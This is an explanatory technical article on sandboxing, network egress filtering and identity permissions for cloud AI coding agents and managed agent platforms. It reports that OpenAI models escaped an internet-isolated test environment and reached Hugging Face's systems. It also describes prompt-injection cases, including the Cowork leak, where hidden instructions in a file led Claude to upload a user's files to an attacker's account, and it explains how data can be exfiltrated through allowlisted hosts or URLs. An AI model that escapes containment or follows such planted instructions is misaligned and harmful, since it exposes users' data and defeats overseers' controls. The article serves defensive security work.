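The claude.ai chat service uses a simpler version of this design. Claude can run code in a container to analyse a file or make a spreadsheet, and the user downloads the result. There is no repository to copy, so the container mostly holds what the user has provided.

Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* says that users never share a container and that Anthropic limits how long each task can run and how long a person can use one container. On individual plans, Claude can download packages from approved sources by default, but new Enterprise organisations start with network access off. Anthropic gives two conflicting defaults for its Team plan, so administrators should check the setting.

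| | Codex cloud | Claude Code cloud session | claude.ai code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Copy of the repository | Copy of the repository | Files the user provides |
| Runs in | Container | Virtual machine | gVisor container |
| Default internet access for the agent | None | Approved sites | Depends on the plan |
| Reused later | State after setup, for up to 12 hours | Disk after setup, for about a week | Nothing |
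| Result | Diff or pull request | Branch or pull request | Files to download |

The container itself holds little of value, but the conversation may have access to much more, such as a user's Google account. Anthropic warns that a malicious file could trick Claude into reading data from a connected service and sending it out through the container. Turning off the container's network access blocks that route but doesn't affect services connected through MCP, which use their own connections.

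### What the agent can still reach

In a cloud session, a script that deletes every file it can find destroys only the copy. If the developer who lost 48,000 files through Windows junctions had been working in a cloud session, the junctions would not have led to any original files. The agent also can't open the user's SSH keys, browser cookies or family photos, because they aren't on the machine. The user's router and office servers are on a different network. On a laptop, the user would need many separate rules to block all of this.

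The agent can still read the whole project, including any passwords that developers have left in the code. It can also read whatever people add to the environment. In Claude Code, everyone who uses an environment can read its variables, so if a company shares one environment, all its users can see any key stored there. Users can also upload keys by accident when they move a local sandbox to Docker's cloud, because any credentials saved in the copied files may go with it.

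The agent usually has some permission to change the project on GitHub, too. In Claude Code, the proxy that holds the user's GitHub login stops Claude from deleting branches, but it doesn't limit which branches Claude can update. Claude could push a change to the main branch without review unless the project's GitHub settings protect that branch. GitHub is stricter with its own cloud agent, Copilot, which can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request.

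Even a comment can have consequences outside the sandbox. Claude Code can watch a pull request, fix problems that reviewers find and reply to the reviewers from the user's GitHub account. Some projects automatically deploy infrastructure when someone posts a certain comment. Anthropic warns that Claude's replies could trigger these deployments, and advises users to consider turning off pull request watching for those projects.

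### Harmful changes that someone merges

As with a local sandbox, harmful code that the agent writes may do nothing until someone runs it elsewhere. Suppose the agent's fix for the checkout page includes a line that sends customers' card numbers to a stranger. The line can't do harm in Codex's offline container, and the tests may well pass. If the developer skims the diff and merges it, the shop's servers will run the line on real customers' card numbers, with network access.

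A harmful line in a build script could run on colleagues' laptops, with access to their keys. A malicious package could run even sooner, because once someone merges it into the main branch, the next Codex setup may install it while the secrets and the internet connection are available.

The main remaining protection is review. Copilot's cloud agent scans its own code for security flaws, vulnerable packages and exposed keys, and a person has to merge the result. By default, GitHub also waits to run the project's automated workflows until someone with permission to change the project approves them. These workflows often run the new code and may have access to deployment keys. The person who asked Copilot for a pull request can't approve it, so nobody can use the agent to get around a rule that requires a second person's approval.

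The evidence on ordinary mistakes in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is fairly reassuring. The paper covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, most of them by five commercial agents and the rest by people. Among those Kraishan could scan, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained a pattern associated with security flaws, compared with 4.6% of people's. Within 90 days of merging, developers had reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. The agents may have had easier tasks, so these figures don't prove that Codex programs better than people.

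In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) looked at 675 security-related pull requests by agents, drawn from the same collection. A code scanner found that 104 of them (15.4%) introduced at least one possible weakness, and developers merged many of those. The 15.4% rate is much higher than Kraishan's 2.9%, but Rabbi and colleagues used a different scanner and looked only at security-related changes. They also had no human comparison group. An alert from either scanner doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

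Neither study measured deliberate sabotage. A reversal usually means someone noticed a problem, and an attacker would try to write a change that nobody notices. Where Kraishan had review records, pull requests from Codex and Devin typically got only one or two quick human reviews. That may be enough for a routine bug fix, but it could easily miss a hidden backdoor.

Mistakes in live systems can affect far more people than mistakes on one laptop. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held a mandatory meeting in March 2026 about several outages, including one related to AI-assisted coding. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a six-hour failure that kept millions of customers from using the checkout and their accounts. Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools, and blamed an engineer who acted on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. The outages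 are therefore weak evidence about the quality of agents' code, but they show how many people a change to a live service can affect.

An attack could spread further if it reached software that other people install. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes how a malicious prompt to an agent that sorted Codex's bug reports could have been the first step towards a backdoor in Codex.

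### Keeping customers apart

On a laptop, the vendor's main security problem is protecting the user's computer from the agent. In the cloud, the vendor's own machines run code that the vendor didn't write and can't trust. For claude.ai, Anthropic had to protect its infrastructure from that code and keep customers from reaching each other's data. Most of the security work before launch was traditional, such as configuring networks and controlling how internal services log in to each other.

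An escape from a local sandbox usually exposes one person's computer, but on a shared server it could also expose other customers' code. The attacker might not need to trick an agent, because a customer can ask one to run hostile code. Vendors therefore separate sessions with technologies such as gVisor or virtual machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also send outgoing traffic through proxies to prevent abuse, since an attacker could otherwise use their servers to attack someone else.

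Isolating sessions from each other doesn't help if the vendor's own code lets an attacker in. Researchers at BeyondTrust, a security company, found such a flaw in Codex cloud. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that each task used a short-lived GitHub token to copy the repository. Codex didn't properly check the branch name, so an attacker could hide a command in it. The container would run the command, which could steal the token.

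SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* adds that the researchers used special characters to hide the command from users, and automated the attack so that it could affect several people working on the same repository before their tokens expired. BeyondTrust reported the flaw in December 2025, and OpenAI fixed it. The attack exploited ordinary code that OpenAI had written around the model and the container, so it didn't have to fool the model or break out of the container. Anthropic's own containment has also failed in this kind of code.

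Customers can't easily check how well a vendor isolates them from one another. Some organisations can run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own infrastructure, but then they have to provide the isolation and network limits themselves.

### Whether running locally keeps code private

Some people prefer local agents because they don't want to upload their code. A cloud session needs a copy of the project, while a local agent sends the model's provider only the prompts and whatever the agent reads.

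The copy can contain more than the current files. Claude Code normally gets the project from GitHub, but sometimes it uploads the repository from the user's computer. For a smaller project, the upload includes the history of every branch, which may contain a password that someone deleted years ago. It also includes uncommitted edits to files that Git tracks. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves out these edits if the file's name suggests that it holds credentials, but it uploads them when it runs directly on Windows.

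Still, running an agent locally keeps less of a project private than people may expect, and Anthropic points out that a sandbox doesn't change this. If the agent has to read most of a project to find a bug, the provider receives most of the project. And if the code is on GitHub, another company already has a complete copy.

A local agent may also send the provider things that a cloud agent could not, such as the user's tax returns. For someone whose code is already public, a cloud session is probably more private.

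Companies with strict rules about their data have more reason to run the agent locally. Organisations that have a zero-data-retention agreement with Anthropic or manage their own encryption keys can't use Claude Code's cloud sessions. The case for running locally is strongest when the company also runs the model on its own hardware, because the agent can then work without sending any code to an outside provider.

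### What users give up

Claude's cloud machines run Linux, whatever system the user's own computer runs. They come with common programming tools, but anything else has to go into the setup script or the project. Personal settings stay on the user's computer, as do hooks and tools installed only there. Users can't open a terminal on the cloud machine, so they have to ask Claude to run each command.

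A cloud agent also can't use the user's local hardware. Docker's cloud sandboxes, for example, have no access to the user's graphics card, USB devices or display, so an agent there couldn't test an app on a phone plugged into the laptop. A test website that a developer could open on localhost when working locally gets a public web address in Docker's cloud.

Private services are harder to replace. An agent on an office laptop may be able to query a test database on the company's network, but a vendor's cloud machine normally can't reach it. Anthropic's network secrets don't solve this, because they work only with services that accept connections from the internet. The company could open the database to the internet to make the agent useful, but that would create a new risk.

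Cloud sessions are also a poor place to leave unfinished work. If Anthropic reclaims an idle machine, Claude's scheduled tasks and any running commands are lost. Code on GitHub survives, but Claude Code can't push changes from its hosted machines to projects on the competing services GitLab and Bitbucket. Developers who need their own hardware or network can use Remote Control to direct Claude from a phone while it runs on their computer. This gives the agent access to that computer again, so they need a local sandbox.

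## Network access and what it lets an agent send out

An agent that has read a secret still needs a way to send it to an attacker, which is nearly always the network. Operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines and cloud sessions all have to control egress, the traffic that leaves an execution environment, and they use much the same tools to do it.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

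When Anthropic launched the Claude Code sandbox, it argued that file limits and network limits only work together. Suppose a hidden comment in a README tells the agent to send the user's SSH key to a stranger. If the sandbox limits only files, and the user has blocked the folder with the key, the agent can't read the key. But with the network open, it can still upload the whole project, including any passwords in it. It can also download and run a harmful program the stranger wrote.

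If the sandbox limits only the network, the upload fails, but the agent can still add a line to `~/.bashrc`. The next terminal the user opens will run that line outside the sandbox, where it can read the key and send it over the user's ordinary connection.

Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits. Anthropic warns that a command could then edit startup files or Claude Code's own settings to gain more access next time. Because of this risk, a downloaded project can't turn off the file limits through its own settings. Users can also accidentally weaken one kind of limit by loosening the other, for example if they make a folder writable and later run programs from it outside the sandbox.

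### A request through a filtering proxy

Most of these products control outbound traffic with a filtering proxy, which checks where a request is going before passing it on. Suppose an agent in Claude Code's sandbox on a laptop runs `curl https://data.example.com/prices.csv` to download a file.

The command has no direct route to the internet. On Linux, it runs in a separate network with no outside connection. On a Mac, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code sets environment variables that contain the proxy's address. `curl` reads them and sends the proxy a request to connect to `data.example.com`.

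Most database drivers ignore these variables, so they can't connect even to an approved host. This failure is inconvenient but safe. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox, by contrast, let programs that ignore the variables connect directly.

The proxy then checks the host name against the user's lists. It refuses any host on the list of denied domains. A request can proceed if its host is on the allowlist, which names the destinations an environment may contact. Claude Code's allowlist starts empty, so the first request to `data.example.com` matches neither list, and the command waits while the user decides. The user can approve the host for this session or permanently. Companies can also set a strict mode, in which the proxy refuses unlisted hosts without asking.

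In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude names the hosts that a command needs, and a second model, instead of the user, reviews them together with the command. An approval covers only that command. In the mode that skips permission prompts, commands can reach unlisted hosts unless the strict setting is on.

An approved name can still lead somewhere unexpected, because its owner chooses its numerical address. The proxy therefore looks up the address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses. Cloud machines get information about themselves, sometimes including credentials, from one of these addresses. Codex has an optional proxy with a similar check, which OpenAI describes as "best-effort" because it can't completely rule out the address changing between the check and the connection.

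If the proxy allows the request, it opens the connection and relays data in both directions. If not, `curl` gets an error and Claude learns which host the proxy refused.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the host name but not the page, the account or the data. The program in the sandbox supplies that host name, and Anthropic warns that code can sometimes name an approved host and reach a different one behind it. Docker gives the same warning about its own network filter.

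A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check much more. However, programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's certificate, which adds setup work and breaks some tools. The proxy also handles every password and file in readable form. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic, but only so that the proxy can add credentials, not to filter the contents.

### From no network to open access

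Vendors disagree about how much access an agent's commands should have at the start:

| Product | Default network access for commands | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a laptop | None | Allowlist or open access |
| Codex cloud, while the agent works | None | Allowlist, reading methods only, or open access |
| Claude Code on a laptop, with the sandbox on | Empty allowlist, with a prompt for each new host | Longer allowlist or strict mode |
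| Claude Code cloud session | Anthropic's "Trusted" allowlist | None, own allowlist or open access |
| Claude Cowork on an Enterprise plan | None | Whatever the administrator allows |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Short allowlist of basic infrastructure | Longer allowlist |

Cutting off network access entirely is the safest choice, but the agent then can't install missing packages or read current documentation. The setting also tends to leave some connections open. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that a cloud session set to "None" can still use connectors, which link Claude to outside services, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. Claude Code also keeps its connection to Anthropic. Anthropic tells administrators that network settings for Cowork don't apply to web search, web fetching, MCP servers or Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's own browser.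 Someone who turns off network access for Cowork therefore has to turn off several other features separately to keep data from leaving.

AgentCore, Amazon's platform for hosting agents, has a similar problem with names. Its Code Interpreter, which runs code for an agent, has three network modes. According to AWS's *Resource management*, public mode allows access to the internet, VPC mode connects the code to a customer's private network, and sandbox mode gives "limited external network access", including to Amazon's S3 file storage. Sandbox mode did not fully isolate the code. BeyondTrust (2026) reports that AWS rolled back an earlier fix, then decided only to reword its documentation, and finally fixed the weakness in April 2026. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, an automated compliance rule, marks a customer-configured interpreter as non-compliant in either sandbox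 or public mode. A company that needs a private network should therefore choose VPC mode and set its own restrictions on that network.

An allowlist lets the agent do more, but useful lists get long. Codex cloud's preset for common dependencies has about 70 domains, and Anthropic's Trusted list has well over 100 entries. They include package registries for about a dozen programming languages, most of which any one project won't use. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes a more careful approach for Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on a project automatically. The allowlist starts with basics such as Ubuntu's package servers, and the developer adds the Python or Node.js group if the project needs it. Docker Sandboxes offers a "Balanced" policy with the usual services already approved and a "Locked Down" policy with none. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes similar levels for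 Kiro Web, another cloud coding agent.

Codex cloud also lets users limit an agent's web requests to GET, which retrieves a page, and two similar methods. This would block the attack described in OpenAI's documentation, in which a malicious bug report contains instructions to send project data by POST, the method for submitting data.

A GET request can also carry data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a website receives the full address of each page requested, and commonly logs it. If the agent puts a secret in the address, the site's owner can read it in the log. Limiting which HTTP methods the agent can use makes it harder to upload a large folder, but a password is short enough to fit in a single address. For ChatGPT, OpenAI has added a check for requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. It either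 blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent. The check has to detect the information, so it can miss some that cutting off network access would stop.

Cached web search lets an agent look things up without contacting the sites. By default, Codex's search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, not from live pages. An attacker therefore can't put up a page and have the agent read it a minute later, and the site presumably gets no request that could contain a secret. The index may still include malicious text, so OpenAI advises users to treat the results as untrusted. If a user gives Codex full access to the computer, search switches to live results by default, which removes this protection along with the sandbox.

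Open access is reasonable for a disposable environment that has no credentials and only public code, though the agent could still download malware or attack other machines from it. Codex users can end up with open access by mistake, because on a laptop separate settings turn on the network and the proxy that enforces an allowlist. If users turn on only the network, commands can contact any address, while turning on only the proxy leaves commands with no network access.

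### OpenAI's policy for its own staff

OpenAI's internal network policy for Codex allows requests to expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). The published example allows Microsoft's login page and `*.openai.com`, which covers all of OpenAI's subdomains. It blocks `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. Employees can use only cached web search, and they can't override rules that administrators set as requirements.

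Blocking `pastebin.com` prevents an employee in a hurry from approving access to it, which they could do if the site were just unlisted. The policy can't block every site where a stranger could collect data, so approvals still matter. OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer for requests that would cross the sandbox boundary, so a second model may give the approval instead of a person.

The example also lets Codex connect to localhost, which is useful for testing a website on the same machine but gives the agent a route to any unprotected database there. OpenAI logs how often the network limits block a connection or prompt the user, and uses those logs to adjust the rollout. OpenAI gives no figures, so the policy is better evidence of what the company considers practical than of how many leaks it prevents.

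### The Claude Cowork leak

Claude Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to a list of approved domains, partly to prevent attackers from stealing users' files (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Two days after Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could steal a user's files through one of those domains.

The list included `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs that address to reach the model. Anthropic's customers can also store files through it. The key in an upload request determines whose account receives the file, so an upload to a stranger's account goes to the same host as an upload to the user's own account.

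In the attack, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist.

The virtual machine's isolation worked, and the proxy applied its rule correctly. The mistake was assuming that any data can safely be sent to a trusted destination. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a domain also approves everything a program can do there. For `api.anthropic.com`, that included uploading files to any customer's account. New features on the service can also expand the grant without anyone editing the list.

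Such leaks are hard to spot afterwards, because the log shows a successful, authorised request to a normal address.

Anthropic couldn't remove the address from the list without breaking Cowork, so it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. Cowork gives each virtual machine a session token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it. If Claude tries to upload a file with an attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

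Anthropic's servers couldn't easily have made this check. The attacker's key was valid, and a request from Cowork looks the same to the servers as one from any other customer's program. Only the virtual machine has the information needed to tell that a request came from a Cowork session and which token belongs to that session.

The check runs in the same virtual machine as the code it restricts, so a program that gained full control of that machine might be able to get around it. Cowork's newer design avoids this problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run in Anthropic's cloud by default, and all their traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the sandbox can't reconfigure. Some existing desktop installations still run sessions locally.

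Anthropic presents the leak as a risk it missed, but PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* says the flaw was already known in Claude's code execution environment and that Anthropic hadn't fixed it before releasing Cowork. If so, Anthropic's problem was partly a slow response and not just a gap in its understanding of allowlists.

### Other approved services with the same weakness

Anthropic could tie requests to a session because it runs both Cowork and the service that received the files. A company can't do the same for most of the other services on its allowlist.

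Claude Code's Trusted list includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, which cover storage services where anyone can open an account. If a hidden instruction included a key to a stranger's storage there, checking only the host name wouldn't distinguish that storage from the user's own. Docker's *Policies* warns that approving `github.com` allows access to everything on the site, including anything its users have posted. Claude Code's cloud sessions reduce that risk by sending GitHub operations through a separate proxy, which lets API requests reach only the repositories attached to the session. OpenAI's entry for `*.openai.com` deserves the same scrutiny because OpenAI's API also accepts file uploads from its customers.

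Allowing a more specific host name can help, but only for services that put the customer's name in the host name. Amazon's storage is divided into buckets, and a request can name the bucket either in the host name or later in the address, where a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't see it. In the analysis sandbox of another Anthropic app, Anthropic blocks the general storage addresses but lets users approve a host name that contains a particular bucket. An agent can then reach the company's own bucket but not other customers' buckets.

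For other services, a company can run a decrypting proxy that checks accounts, or keep a local copy of whatever the agent needs from the site. Both take more work than adding a line to an allowlist, which is probably why long lists of broad domains are still common.

### Whether custom software is the weak point

Anthropic concluded from the Cowork leak and its other incidents that the weakest layer is usually the one a company built itself. gVisor, seccomp and the software that runs virtual machines held up across its products, while its own proxy failed. Attackers and researchers have spent years looking for flaws in the established tools, whereas a new proxy may have had a few months of review by the team that wrote it.

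Anthropic's sandbox runtime failed to enforce an empty allowlist properly, and Claude Code ran project hooks before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In OpenAI's Codex cloud, a flaw in the code around the container, rather than in the container itself, exposed GitHub tokens.

The Cowork leak is a weaker example of the risk of custom proxies than Anthropic suggests. A company has to write its own allowlist whichever proxy it uses, and an established proxy with the same allowlist would also have let the upload through, because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed the leak with another custom proxy, because no standard product recognized Cowork's session tokens.

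The evidence also comes from one company and doesn't show how hard anyone attacked each layer. An attacker who can send files out through an approved address has no reason to attack the virtual machine, so it may have held partly because nobody needed to break it. Established software has serious bugs too, such as the one in runc that let a container reach the host's files.

The strongest counterexample is from July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a test environment that the company had tried to cut off from the internet and reached Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The software that failed was another company's established package service, which OpenAI hosted so that its sandboxes could install software.

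Mature software is still a sensible choice for isolation, because a company is unlikely to write a better virtual machine than the existing ones. But a mature product may have been tested mostly in a different role. A package service normally deals with programmers and build systems, and its developers may not have expected it to be the only barrier between a capable model and the internet.

### Shared services are part of the boundary

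OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet connection of their own, but the package service did, because it had to download packages. The sandboxes' isolation from the internet therefore depended on the security of the package service, which a diagram of the sandbox alone would not have shown.

Any shared service that a sandbox can reach is part of the sandbox's boundary, and a company has to secure it as such. These services include package services, storage, proxies and the vendor's own API. The company needs to know what each one can contact, whether it accepts uploads, and who else can read what it stores. In the Cowork case, the network filter allowed connections only to approved services, but one of them could store files for an attacker.

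Shared services can also connect sandboxes that are supposed to be separate. If two agents can read and write to the same store, they can exchange data even though neither can contact the other directly. A malicious instruction or a stolen key could then spread from one task to another. Giving each session its own storage or making the shared store read-only for agents prevents this.

OpenAI says it has since built more controls to isolate its riskier workloads, so a break-in at one workload or supporting service should not be enough by itself to reach the internet or other internal networks. A smaller company could apply the same idea by filling a package store in advance and then disconnecting it from the internet. Agents could install anything already in the store, but someone would have to review and add each new package, so an agent that needed one on a Friday night might have to wait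 until Monday.

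## Agent frameworks and managed platforms

A company that builds an agent into its own product has to decide who supplies the sandbox, the network rules and the logs. It can overlook this decision because people use the word "framework" for both software libraries and hosted services.

A library is code that a developer adds to a program. OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and the Claude Agent SDK are libraries. The Claude Agent SDK lets developers build on the harness from Claude Code. The library runs the agent's loop inside the company's program, so the agent's rights depend on where the company runs that program. The agent gets the rights of the developer's account if the program runs on a laptop, or the server's rights if it runs on a server.

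A managed platform also supplies the machine, the identity and the logs. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), a company with a working harness still needs an isolated place to run code the model writes, a safe way to supply credentials, and a record of each step in case the agent does something surprising. An agent that works for hours also needs a machine that stays up, a workspace for its files, and a history that survives a crash.

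An agent written with a given library can run in several places. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, ADK agents can run on Google's agent platform, its general container service or its version of Kubernetes. Agents written with Google's or OpenAI's library can also run on AWS's own platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Someone who knows only that an agent uses the Agents SDK therefore can't work out what it can reach.

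Product names change often. In April 2026, Google Cloud renamed Vertex AI Agent Engine to Agent Runtime and made it part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Many guides and security reports still use the old name.

Platforms also differ in whose harness they run. AgentCore Runtime and Google's Agent Runtime were built to host a customer's own agent code. With Claude Managed Agents, the customer chooses a model, a prompt and some tools, and Anthropic runs the agent loop. AWS now offers a managed harness too, and Google released a preview of one in May 2026.

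### One bucket or all of them

In the cloud, an agent usually acts under a role, which is a software identity with a list of permissions. Google calls its version a service account. The platform gives the agent temporary credentials for the role, and each cloud service checks the role's permissions before carrying out a request.

Suppose a company wants an agent to summarise invoices, which it keeps in an Amazon storage bucket called `example-invoices`. The role could include this permission:

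```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
}
```

`s3:GetObject` allows the agent to read files, and the last line limits this to one bucket. A developer in a hurry might write this instead:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::*/*"
}
```

The asterisk in place of the bucket's name matches any bucket. Unless another rule blocks it, the agent can now read every file in every bucket in the company's account, which might include payroll records and database backups. The agent summarises invoices equally well under both policies, so ordinary testing won't reveal the difference.

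A strong sandbox doesn't limit what an agent can reach through its role. The microVM around an AgentCore session keeps the agent out of other sessions' memory and files, but the agent reads a bucket by sending a request to Amazon's storage service, which checks only whether the role permits it. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in the microVM can obtain the role's credentials. A script the agent runs could therefore bypass a harness rule against opening the payroll bucket by sending the request directly, so access has to be restricted in the role itself.

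### Three platforms compared

| | AgentCore Runtime | Google's Agent Runtime | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What isolates the agent | A microVM for each session | A Google-managed project for each deployed agent | A sandbox for each session, with the harness outside |
| Whose identity it uses | A role in the customer's account | A Google-managed service account, the customer's own, or a separate identity for the agent | Logins that the customer supplies for each tool |
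| What it can reach at first | Whatever the role allows | Whatever the chosen identity allows | The files and tools that the customer attaches |
| Who controls the network | Customer chooses public access or its own private network | Public access by default, which the customer can block or reroute | Customer sets rules for the environment, or uses its own network |

An AgentCore session can last up to eight hours but ends after 15 minutes without activity. According to AWS's *microVMs*, the platform then destroys the whole microVM, so the next session starts clean.

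The isolation between sessions is strong, but AWS doesn't check which user a session belongs to. Suppose a shop's support app contacts AgentCore through one AWS identity on behalf of all its customers. If the app accepts a session ID from the customer's browser, one customer could send another's ID and join that person's conversation. The app's developers are responsible for tracking which session belongs to whom. For sensitive services, AWS recommends a separate AWS identity for each user or group of users.

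AWS also offers runtime instances, which are virtual servers in the customer's own account. Several agents can work on one instance and share a folder of code, tests and documentation. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that these agents are not isolated from each other, even if each has its own container, so all of them have to be trustworthy. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS suggests using instances together with microVMs, with a coordinating agent in a microVM that sends long jobs to workers on instances. A company that does this should not put an agent that reads strangers' email on the same instance as an agent with access to production.

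AWS's managed harness runs inside the session's microVM. It checks the format of incoming requests but not the meaning of the prompts, and anyone who passes the login check can use every tool the customer has attached. AWS's *Security and access controls* warns that a caller who is allowed to change the model settings can redirect the agent's requests, along with its signed credentials, to a server of the caller's choice. AWS advises customers to remove those settings from requests by people they don't fully trust.

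A standard agent on Google's platform can reach the public internet but not the customer's private network. *Vertex AI Agent Engine Networking Overview*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes two alternatives. VPC Service Controls puts a perimeter around the customer's Google services and blocks the public internet. A private connection sends the agent's traffic through the customer's network, where the customer can filter it.

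With the private connection, the agent has no route to the internet until the customer sets one up. This default is safe but confuses people. One user in the forum thread got a "network is unreachable" error when trying to send data to an outside monitoring service, and another couldn't get the agent to find servers on the company's own network. A frustrated developer might switch back to the standard setup, where everything works and nothing filters the traffic.

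### What the default identities could reach

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the starter toolkit for AgentCore. With a few commands, the toolkit set up an agent along with its memory, its container image and its role. An agent with the default role had access to much more than its own resources:

- It could read and alter the memories of every other agent in the same AWS account, if it knew a memory's ID.
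- It could download every container image in the account, including images for software unrelated to agents.
- It could start any other agent.
- It could run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which have roles of their own.

The last two permissions let an agent with few rights use those of an agent with more. Suppose a company has a bot that answers questions about the canteen menu and another agent that handles personnel files. An attacker who took over the menu bot could ask the personnel agent to do things the bot had no permission to do.

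Requiring a memory's ID gave little protection, because Unit 42 found such an ID in an agent's container image, which the default role could also download.

AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation that they are meant for development and testing. Unit 42 had reported the problem in November 2025, and AWS clarified its position in January 2026.

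A default that works immediately is useful to someone trying out a platform, and it's hard to write a narrow role before knowing what an agent will need. But the toolkit created the agent's memory and image repository, so it could have named them in the role. AWS's sample role for its newer managed harness is similarly narrow about memory, allowing access only to the harness's own.

AWS's *Runtime Permissions* now directs new projects to the AgentCore CLI instead of the toolkit, but AWS gives the same warning about the policies the CLI generates. As of December 2026, the standard role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* doesn't give an agent access to other agents' memories or code interpreters. It still allows an agent to download every container image in the account's region, so a developer who copies the role unchanged will expose any source code or keys in those images.

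Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports a similar problem in Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine. By default, agents ran under a service account that Google created and managed. This account could read every file in every Cloud Storage bucket in the customer's project, as in the second invoice policy.

The account could also download private container images with Google's own code and read deployment files in the Google-managed project where the agent ran. Google told Unit 42 that other controls prevented the account from altering the production images, so an attacker couldn't have used it to plant code in other customers' agents.

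Unit 42 had also worried about access to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which requires passing two separate checks. The default account passed only one, so it couldn't read anyone's email. Unit 42 still objected that customers couldn't tighten the check the account did pass. If an administrator later granted the missing permission for some other reason, nothing else would block access.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts its services use, and recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes this as addressing the issue, but the revised documentation protects only customers who follow it. Google Cloud's Chinese-language guide *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制* states that these default accounts may have read access to all of a project's Cloud Storage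 and BigQuery data.

Neither investigation measured how often attackers take over agents. Unit 42 assumed that an attacker already controlled one, and in the Google test the researchers deployed a malicious agent. Palo Alto Networks also sells products that look for excessive permissions. But AWS confirmed in its statement that the toolkit's roles were too broad, and Google didn't publicly dispute what its default account could read. These permissions are important for estimating blast radius because an agent can misuse them by mistake as well as in an attack.

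### A separate identity for each agent

Google now offers a better alternative to the shared service account. Its agent identity feature, generally available since April 2026, gives each deployed agent its own identity. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the agent can by default use a model and reach its own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes. The customer has to grant any other access, such as to a storage bucket.

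Google also ties the agent's access tokens to the environment where the agent runs. If an attacker copies a token and tries to use it on another computer, Google's services refuse the request. The token still works inside the agent's own environment, so an attacker who can give the agent instructions doesn't need to copy it.

Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* explains that an agent runs under the default account, or one the customer has chosen, unless the developer selects agent identity at deployment. A company that deployed its agents before April 2026 should check which identity they have.

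A separate identity also helps after something goes wrong. If several agents share an account, the logs may show only that account. With agent identity and logging turned on, a company can see which agent opened a file and which person, if any, it was acting for. *Google adds agent controls to VPC Service Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has since let companies use these identities in their network perimeter rules.

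Companies can also write policies that forbid all their agents from taking certain actions, regardless of what other permissions the agents have. These policies are easy to get wrong. One example in Google's documentation has a comment that it stops agents from creating or deleting storage buckets, but the permissions it lists are for deleting buckets and creating roles. An agent under that policy could still create a bucket if another rule allowed it.

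### Moving the harness out of the sandbox

The first version of Claude Managed Agents put the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container. Anthropic has since separated them, partly for practical reasons and partly to keep credentials away from the code Claude writes.

If the container failed, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped some data or the container had gone offline. They could have opened a shell inside to look, but the container often held a customer's data, so in practice they couldn't debug it.

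In the new design, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a command and getting text back. If the container fails, the harness passes the error to Claude, which can try again in a new container. The new container starts from a standard setup, so Claude may have to redo work that existed only in the old one. If the harness crashes, another copy reads the session log and continues from the last recorded event.

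The separation also made the service respond faster. Anthropic measured the time to first token, the wait before the model starts producing text. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%.

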